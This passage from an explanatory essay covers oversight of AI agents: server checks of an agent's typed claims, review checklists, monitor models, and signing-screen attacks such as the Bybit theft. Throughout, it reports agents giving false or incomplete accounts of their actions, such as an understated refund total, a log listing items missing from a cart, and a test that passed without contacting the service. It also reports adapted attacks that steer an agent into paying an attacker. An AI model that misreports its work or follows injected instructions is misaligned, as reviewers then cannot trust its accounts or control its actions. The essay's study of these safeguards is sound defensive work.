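Alessa and colleagues also measured how often a summary favoured the beginning of its source over the rest. The average in the published version was 10% of cases. A summary that favoured the beginning of the earthquake clause would keep the exclusion and drop the exception for fire. Many homeowners missed that exception even with the full text in front of them, and those who saw only the summary would have no way to find it.

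## Displays that check what the explanation claims

A refund reviewer who reads only the model's explanation can't tell where it differs from the shop's records, unless a program compares the two first. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a system that does this for part of what a model claims.

### Claims in fields

Programs can't reliably check free prose, so the model also has to fill in a form stating the action's purpose, the tool, the expected effect, the risk level, its own uncertainty, and any untrusted material it drew on, such as an email. Zhu and Wang call these entries typed claims and treat them all as unproven.

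A server outside the model's control then loads its own current records of what the user asked for, what the tool does, what the policy permits and what the agent has read. It compares each claim with the matching record and makes one of three decisions:

- **Deny**, if a claim contradicts an important fact, such as the tool, the target, the amount or the destination.
- **Review**, if the model reports high uncertainty, understates the risk, or makes a claim that the server has no usable record to check. A person then decides.
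- **Allow**, if every claim matches and the action isn't high-risk.

High-risk actions go to a person even when every claim matches, so a batch of refunds would normally still reach the reviewer. These false claims about the batch would have different results:

| Field | False claim | Fact that exposes it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Delete duplicate records | The manager asked for refunds | Deny |
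| Tool | Payment search | The agent has called the refund tool | Deny |
| Effect | Refunds of at most 4,500 dollars | The refunds add up to 4,650 dollars | Deny |
| Untrusted material | None | The agent read a customer's email | Deny |
| Risk | Low | The shop rates refunds as high-risk | Review |

The server combines this decision with the ordinary permission check and any other controls, and applies the strictest result. If the policy forbids a refund, the server blocks it regardless of the explanation. The model may add a short prose summary for people to read, but the server never uses it to permit an action. After a person approves an action, the server must load the facts again and repeat the comparison, a step that Zhu and Wang specify but did not test.

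### Actual, claimed and authorised amounts

For amounts, the server applies this rule:

actual amount ≤ claimed amount ≤ authorised amount

Suppose the shop has authorised refunds of up to 5,000 dollars, and the forty refunds add up to 4,650.

| Actual | Claimed | Authorised | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,650 | 4,700 | 5,000 | The amounts pass |
| 4,650 | 4,500 | 5,000 | Deny: the refunds exceed the claim |
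| 4,650 | 6,000 | 5,000 | Deny: the claim exceeds the authorisation |

An ordinary spending limit would pass the batch with the 4,500-dollar claim, because the actual payment is within what the shop authorised. But a reviewer who relied on the claim would think the payment was smaller than it is. With the 6,000-dollar claim, the payment is also within the limit, but the claim overstates the model's authority.

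The rule allows vague claims. A model could enter "up to 5,000 dollars" for every batch, however small, and never break the rule. The approval screen should therefore show the actual total, which the server has, instead of the claimed one.

### The claim about double charges

Zhu and Wang's fields include the number of records, the amount and the destination, but none covers the reason for a refund. The model would put its claim about double charges in the summary, which the server doesn't check. Unless the server's record of the request listed the eligible charges, the reviewer would see a false claim beside correct fields.

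The payment ledger, the shop's record of every charge and refund, shows that the sentence is false. For each refund, the form could require the model to enter the number of the customer's other payment. The server would then check whether that payment meets the double-charge condition. No payment would pass for the three customers who paid only once. If the model invented a number, the server would deny the batch. If the model left the field empty, the server would send the batch to the reviewer with the three gaps marked.

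Comparing only the number of refunds would be a weaker test. If the ledger contains 37 double charges for March and the server authorises 37 refunds, a batch of 40 breaks the rule. But if the ledger contains 45 double charges and the agent missed eight, a batch with 37 correct refunds and three wrong ones would pass, because 40 is less than 45.

Whoever thinks to add the payment-number field could instead write the double-charge condition as a formal property, which would catch this error just as well without any claim from the model. Typed claims are more useful when the action is permitted but differs from its description, as with the claim of 4,500 dollars. A property that covers only the action and the shop's records can't detect that difference.

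### How the claim checks performed

Zhu and Wang wrote 136 scenarios, 17 for each of eight kinds of task, such as creating an expense or exporting records. They put a serious contradiction in 96 of them, and the full check allowed none of the 96. They also tested weaker versions of the check. The counts below were calculated from the published rates.

| What the server required | Contradictions allowed, out of 96 |
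|---|---|
| Any written justification | 60 |
| A complete form, with the values unchecked | 55 |
| Tool, target and amounts that match the action | 35 |
| Claims that match all the server's facts | 0 |

Requiring a justification stopped nothing by itself. The other 36 contradictions involved high-risk tools, which go to a person anyway. The full check's perfect score shows only that the program follows its rules, because the same rules defined the right answers. It doesn't show how many of a real agent's false claims would be about something the form covers.

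Zhu and Wang also adapted twelve attacks from a banking benchmark, in which the agent proposes a payment to an attacker instead of doing the user's task. The weaker versions of the check held all twelve for review because the payments were high-risk, while the full check denied them. If reviewers caught such attacks only 13.6% of the time, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, they would have approved about ten of the twelve.

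The results were weaker when models wrote the claims. With four hosted models, the server reached the expected decision on 71 of 96 first attempts. In the other 25, one small model produced 17 forms that the program couldn't read, and the service that ran another model failed eight times. After a round of automatic feedback, the server reached the expected decision on 66 of 96 attempts. When the models had to repair a claim with a planted defect, it reached the expected decision on 19 of 32.

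None of the 64 attempts that should have been denied was permitted. Bad forms therefore led to extra reviews rather than false approvals, although extra requests can tire reviewers. Stronger models would probably fill in the form more reliably. The tests involved no human participants, so they can't show whether reviewers would understand the check's results or make better decisions with them.

### A checklist based on the agent's own log

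Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested people in three studies at Microsoft, with twelve participants each. In the first study, participants gave tasks to the web-browsing agent Magentic-UI and reviewed its work using the usual log of steps. In one case, the log recorded three items added to a restaurant order, but the cart contained two, and the participant believed the log. In another task, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's aquarium ticket and guessed it in six runs, and only three of those six participants noticed.

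The next study compared three ways of summarising finished work: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a list of requirements and assumptions. If someone asked for a Friday train fare, a requirement would be that the search covered Friday. An assumption is a choice the agent made without being told, such as which kind of ticket to price. For the refund batch, the agent's rule that two equal payments within a week are a double charge would be an assumption.

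The counts in this table follow from the published percentages.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly, out of 23 | Right answers judged correctly, out of 12 | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 (39%) | 11 | 427 seconds |
| Text with links | 12 (52%) | 10 | 294 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 (65%) | 12 | 542 seconds |

The list did best, but each display was tested on its own three tasks, so the list's tasks may have had errors that were easier to spot. People also spent the most time on the list. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable.

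### What twelve people can show

The final study tested a complete interface built around the list. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, with links to the relevant steps and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary log. Half of the answers were wrong.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, with a small correction for small samples. When participants correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took an average of 229.6 seconds with the new interface and 270.8 with the log. The spread, measured as a standard deviation, was about 61.7 seconds, so

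g = (229.6 − 270.8) / 61.7 × 0.97 = −0.65

The minus sign means that the new interface was faster.

| Measure | Log | New interface | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to find an error | 270.8 s | 229.6 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence after missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

If individual results follow bell curves, a g of 0.65 means that a randomly chosen result with the better display beats one with the other display about 68% of the time. A g of 0.18 gives 55%, close to the 50% expected by chance, and a g of 0.85 gives 73%.

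The intervals for speed and accuracy include zero, so the interface may have had no effect on either. The interval for confidence barely excludes zero, and the calculation treats several judgments by the same person as independent. A study of twelve people who each try both displays can reliably detect only effects of about 0.9 or more. Detecting a true accuracy gain of 0.18 would take roughly 240 people.

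The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy improved only because they rejected two right answers with the log and none with the new interface. The equivalent of false approvals therefore stayed the same, but people became more confident in them.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks raised people's confidence. The researchers had placed the ticks by hand according to the agent's log, so the ticks repeated the agent's explanation in a more official form. If the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the interface still showed a tick. Zhu and Wang's server would instead compare a claim with an independent record, such as the contents of the cart. The study gives reason to distrust ticks based on the model's own account, but it doesn't show how people would respond to ticks based on independent checks.

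Twelve people are enough to find ways a display can mislead, but too few to measure how often it will. One participant said a tick made the system seem completely confident. Participants often checked parts that were easy to confirm, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. A refund reviewer could make the same mistake by adding up the forty amounts without opening the ledger.

### Pointing reviewers to the evidence

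Another approach uses a separate model, called a monitor, to look for decisions that a person should check. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026), an ordinary program first sorts the agent's history into episodes. Each episode links a request to the agent's actions and response, with a reference to the source of each piece. The monitor then reads the sorted history and lists decisions that need checking, with the evidence for each. For the refund batch, it might report that the agent matched customers by name and amount, and link to the search that matched them.

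Sun and colleagues tested monitors on 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitors received only the part of each session before the objection. The two best, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, cited at least some of the right evidence in 61 sessions, compared with 55 when given the unsorted history. In the other 39 sessions, a reviewer who followed the links would have seen none of the relevant evidence.

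A model that gets better at finding evidence may also not get better at explaining it. In another experiment, researchers changed a program's behavior in ways that its existing tests did not detect. With the sorted history, GPT-5.6 Sol's score for locating the altered code rose from 0.46 to 0.67, but its score for explaining the change stayed at 0.60. A reviewer might therefore see a link to the right ledger entry beside a wrong explanation of what it means.

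Sun and colleagues also added their method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for five research tasks based on real problems. In one, a test of a connection to an outside service had passed by reusing a stored response, without contacting the service. Codex did not mention this on its own, but with the added review it reported that the connection was still unverified. A reviewer who is told that a test passed needs to know this. Five chosen cases can't show how often the method would find such gaps, and the experiments did not measure whether people made better decisions with the monitor's reports.

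### When the screen and the action differ

All of these displays fail if the action on the screen isn't the one that runs. In February 2025, thieves exploited this kind of mismatch to steal about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025).

Bybit kept the money in a wallet that released it only after at least three authorised people had signed. A statement by the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) traces the attack to the compromised computer of a developer who worked on the wallet's software. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstruct what the attackers' code did when a Bybit employee was about to sign a transfer:

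1. It saved a copy of the real transfer.
2. It replaced the transfer with a different operation and sent that for signature.
3. It put the original transfer back on the web page, with the new signature attached.

The page therefore probably showed the other signers an ordinary transfer. Their signing devices received the altered data, but as long strings of characters that few people can read. The clearest sign of the change was an operation type of 1 instead of 0. Type 1 lets outside code change the wallet's settings, and the attackers used it to replace the wallet's program with theirs. Even a signer who noticed the digit might have approved it, because Bybit had signed a legitimate type 1 operation in January.

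The wallet's automatic check worked as designed, confirming that enough authorised people had signed exactly the data that ran. The human reviews all failed because the signers relied on the same web page.

A simple formal check could have stopped the theft, for instance one requiring that the operation be type 0 and the recipient be one of Bybit's own wallets. Rivas and colleagues suggest that an internal service with such rules might have prevented it. Operations like the one in January would need a separate approval process. The check would have to run before people signed, because the attackers submitted the signed transaction themselves.

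*Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (Syed, Khan and Akrama, 2026) proposes a check at that point. Independent programs decode the exact data awaiting signature and compare it with the payment details the customer confirmed. In a simplified test with artificial requests, the check rejected all 1,200 faulty ones and accepted all 3,000 valid ones. But when the researchers gave the attacker control of the service that records customers' wishes, malicious requests passed, and only a separate spending limit contained the loss. Zhu and Wang's server has a similar weakness because it relies on its record of what the user asked for.

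European payment rules, as Syed and colleagues describe them, require the code that confirms a payment to be specific to one amount and one payee, and the code becomes invalid if either changes. Approval of the refund batch should likewise lapse if the agent adds a forty-first refund or changes a card. The shop would then run only the batch the reviewer approved, but the claim about double charges could still be false.

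### Sentences built from the transaction

Tying an approval to exact data doesn't help people who can't read the data. In May 2026, a group of wallet developers, security firms and the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, launched a standard to make transactions readable. In *Clear Signing*, Bruikman (2026) describes the goal as "What You See Is What You Sign".

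A developer writes a description of each operation once, with gaps for the values, such as "Send {value} to {to}". The wallet fills the gaps from the transaction. For a currency exchange, *Add clear signing to your protocol with ERC-7730* shows a screen with the amount sent, the minimum amount received and the name of the service. No language model writes the text, so the amounts are right if the description and its data sources are right.

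The shop could build its approval screen in this way:

Refund [amount] for order [number]. Other unrefunded payments for this order: [count].

If the program counted only payments of the same amount, the last number would be 1 for each of the 37 customers who paid twice and 0 for each of the three who paid once. The program could list the zeros first. This is the most direct way to combine the two displays, because the reviewer reads an ordinary sentence whose values all come from the shop's records. But the sentence can't show how the agent chose these customers.

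A template can also mislead. Castillo, Rein and colleagues (2024) warn in the draft standard *ERC-7730* that attackers could write descriptions that make dangerous transactions look harmless. Independent reviewers can therefore vouch for a description, and each wallet decides whose reviews to trust. A description also applies only to the contracts it names. That restriction matters because the harmful function in the Bybit theft's contract was named "transfer", so a wallet that relied on the function's name alone could have described the theft as a transfer of zero tokens.

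The values can be deceptive too. An attacker could give a token a name that includes "to" and a trusted person's address, so that the finished sentence seems to name that person as the recipient. Castillo and colleagues recommend showing each value separately as well as in the sentence, and require wallets never to present untrusted information as verified. On the refund screen, a customer's note reading "second charge confirmed" could be mistaken for a verified fact if the template printed it beside facts from the ledger.

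Qin and Duan (2026) provide evidence in *What I Sign Is Not What I See* that readable displays can help. They first showed eight simulated requests to 30 people, most of whom had used wallets for over a year. Forty per cent would have signed a phishing request, but only 23% would have signed a request to move funds between networks. The main experiment randomly assigned 128 experienced users to judge six requests on either an ordinary signing screen or one that added a plain-language summary and a coloured risk label. People with the added information identified risky requests more accurately, felt more confident and found the task less demanding.

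This is a randomised test of approval decisions, which makes it more relevant than most studies of explanations. But the labels gave people strong hints, such as a red warning on a request for unlimited spending, so the benefit may have come from the labels rather than the summaries. The experiment also did not test what happens when a label is wrong.

### Unchecked prose beside checked fields

Suppose the shop adopts typed claims but has no field for double charges. The screen shows ticks beside the tool, the cards and the total, above the model's false statement that all forty customers paid twice. The ticks are correct, but the reviewer may believe the statement because of them, much as a few icons misled some users of the password manager. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that a verified record could raise reviewers' confidence even when the facts behind it are wrong. They recommend measuring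 unsafe approvals rather than trust alone.

The combined display can still be better overall, because the server stops some bad actions before anyone sees them. Let s be the share of bad actions that the server stops, and c the share of the remaining bad actions that the reviewer catches. The total share stopped is

s + (1 − s)c

Suppose a reviewer who sees only the model's prose catches half of all bad actions. If the server stops 30% of bad actions, the combined display does better as long as the reviewer catches more than 29% of the rest. If the server stops only 10%, the reviewer has to catch more than 44%. The bad actions that get past the server may also be harder to recognise, so the reviewer could catch a smaller share of them even if the ticks have no effect on the reviewer. Form fields that catch few real errors are risky because a small loss of attention cancels out their benefit.

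The server can stop contradictions without showing any ticks. The shop could run every check in the background and use the screen for what remains uncertain. Leaving out the ticks would remove the most obvious source of misplaced confidence, but reviewers who didn't know what the server had checked might waste time confirming the cards and amounts again. One plain line naming the checked conditions would save that time and draw less attention than a column of green ticks.

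Removing the model's prose would avoid the problem, but reviewers would lose useful clues about the agent's method. It seems better to keep a short account of the method, separate from the checked facts and labeled as the agent's own and unchecked. Adding the model's arguments against the batch, as in two-sided explanations, might make reviewers more cautious, but those arguments would also be unchecked. The label may not help much, since the word "Verify" beside every instruction did not help Skitka's students. But without some such distinction, the screen would hide the fact that no one had checked the account, much as a deceptive contract under the Restatement hides a missing benefit.

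The shop could measure the effect of the ticks. It would run the same checks on the same batches for every reviewer, plant the same false sentences in the prose, and show ticks to a randomly chosen half of the reviewers. If that half made more false approvals, the shop should keep the checks and remove the ticks. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study doesn't isolate the effect of ticks, because their interface added ticks, links, highlights and assumptions at once.
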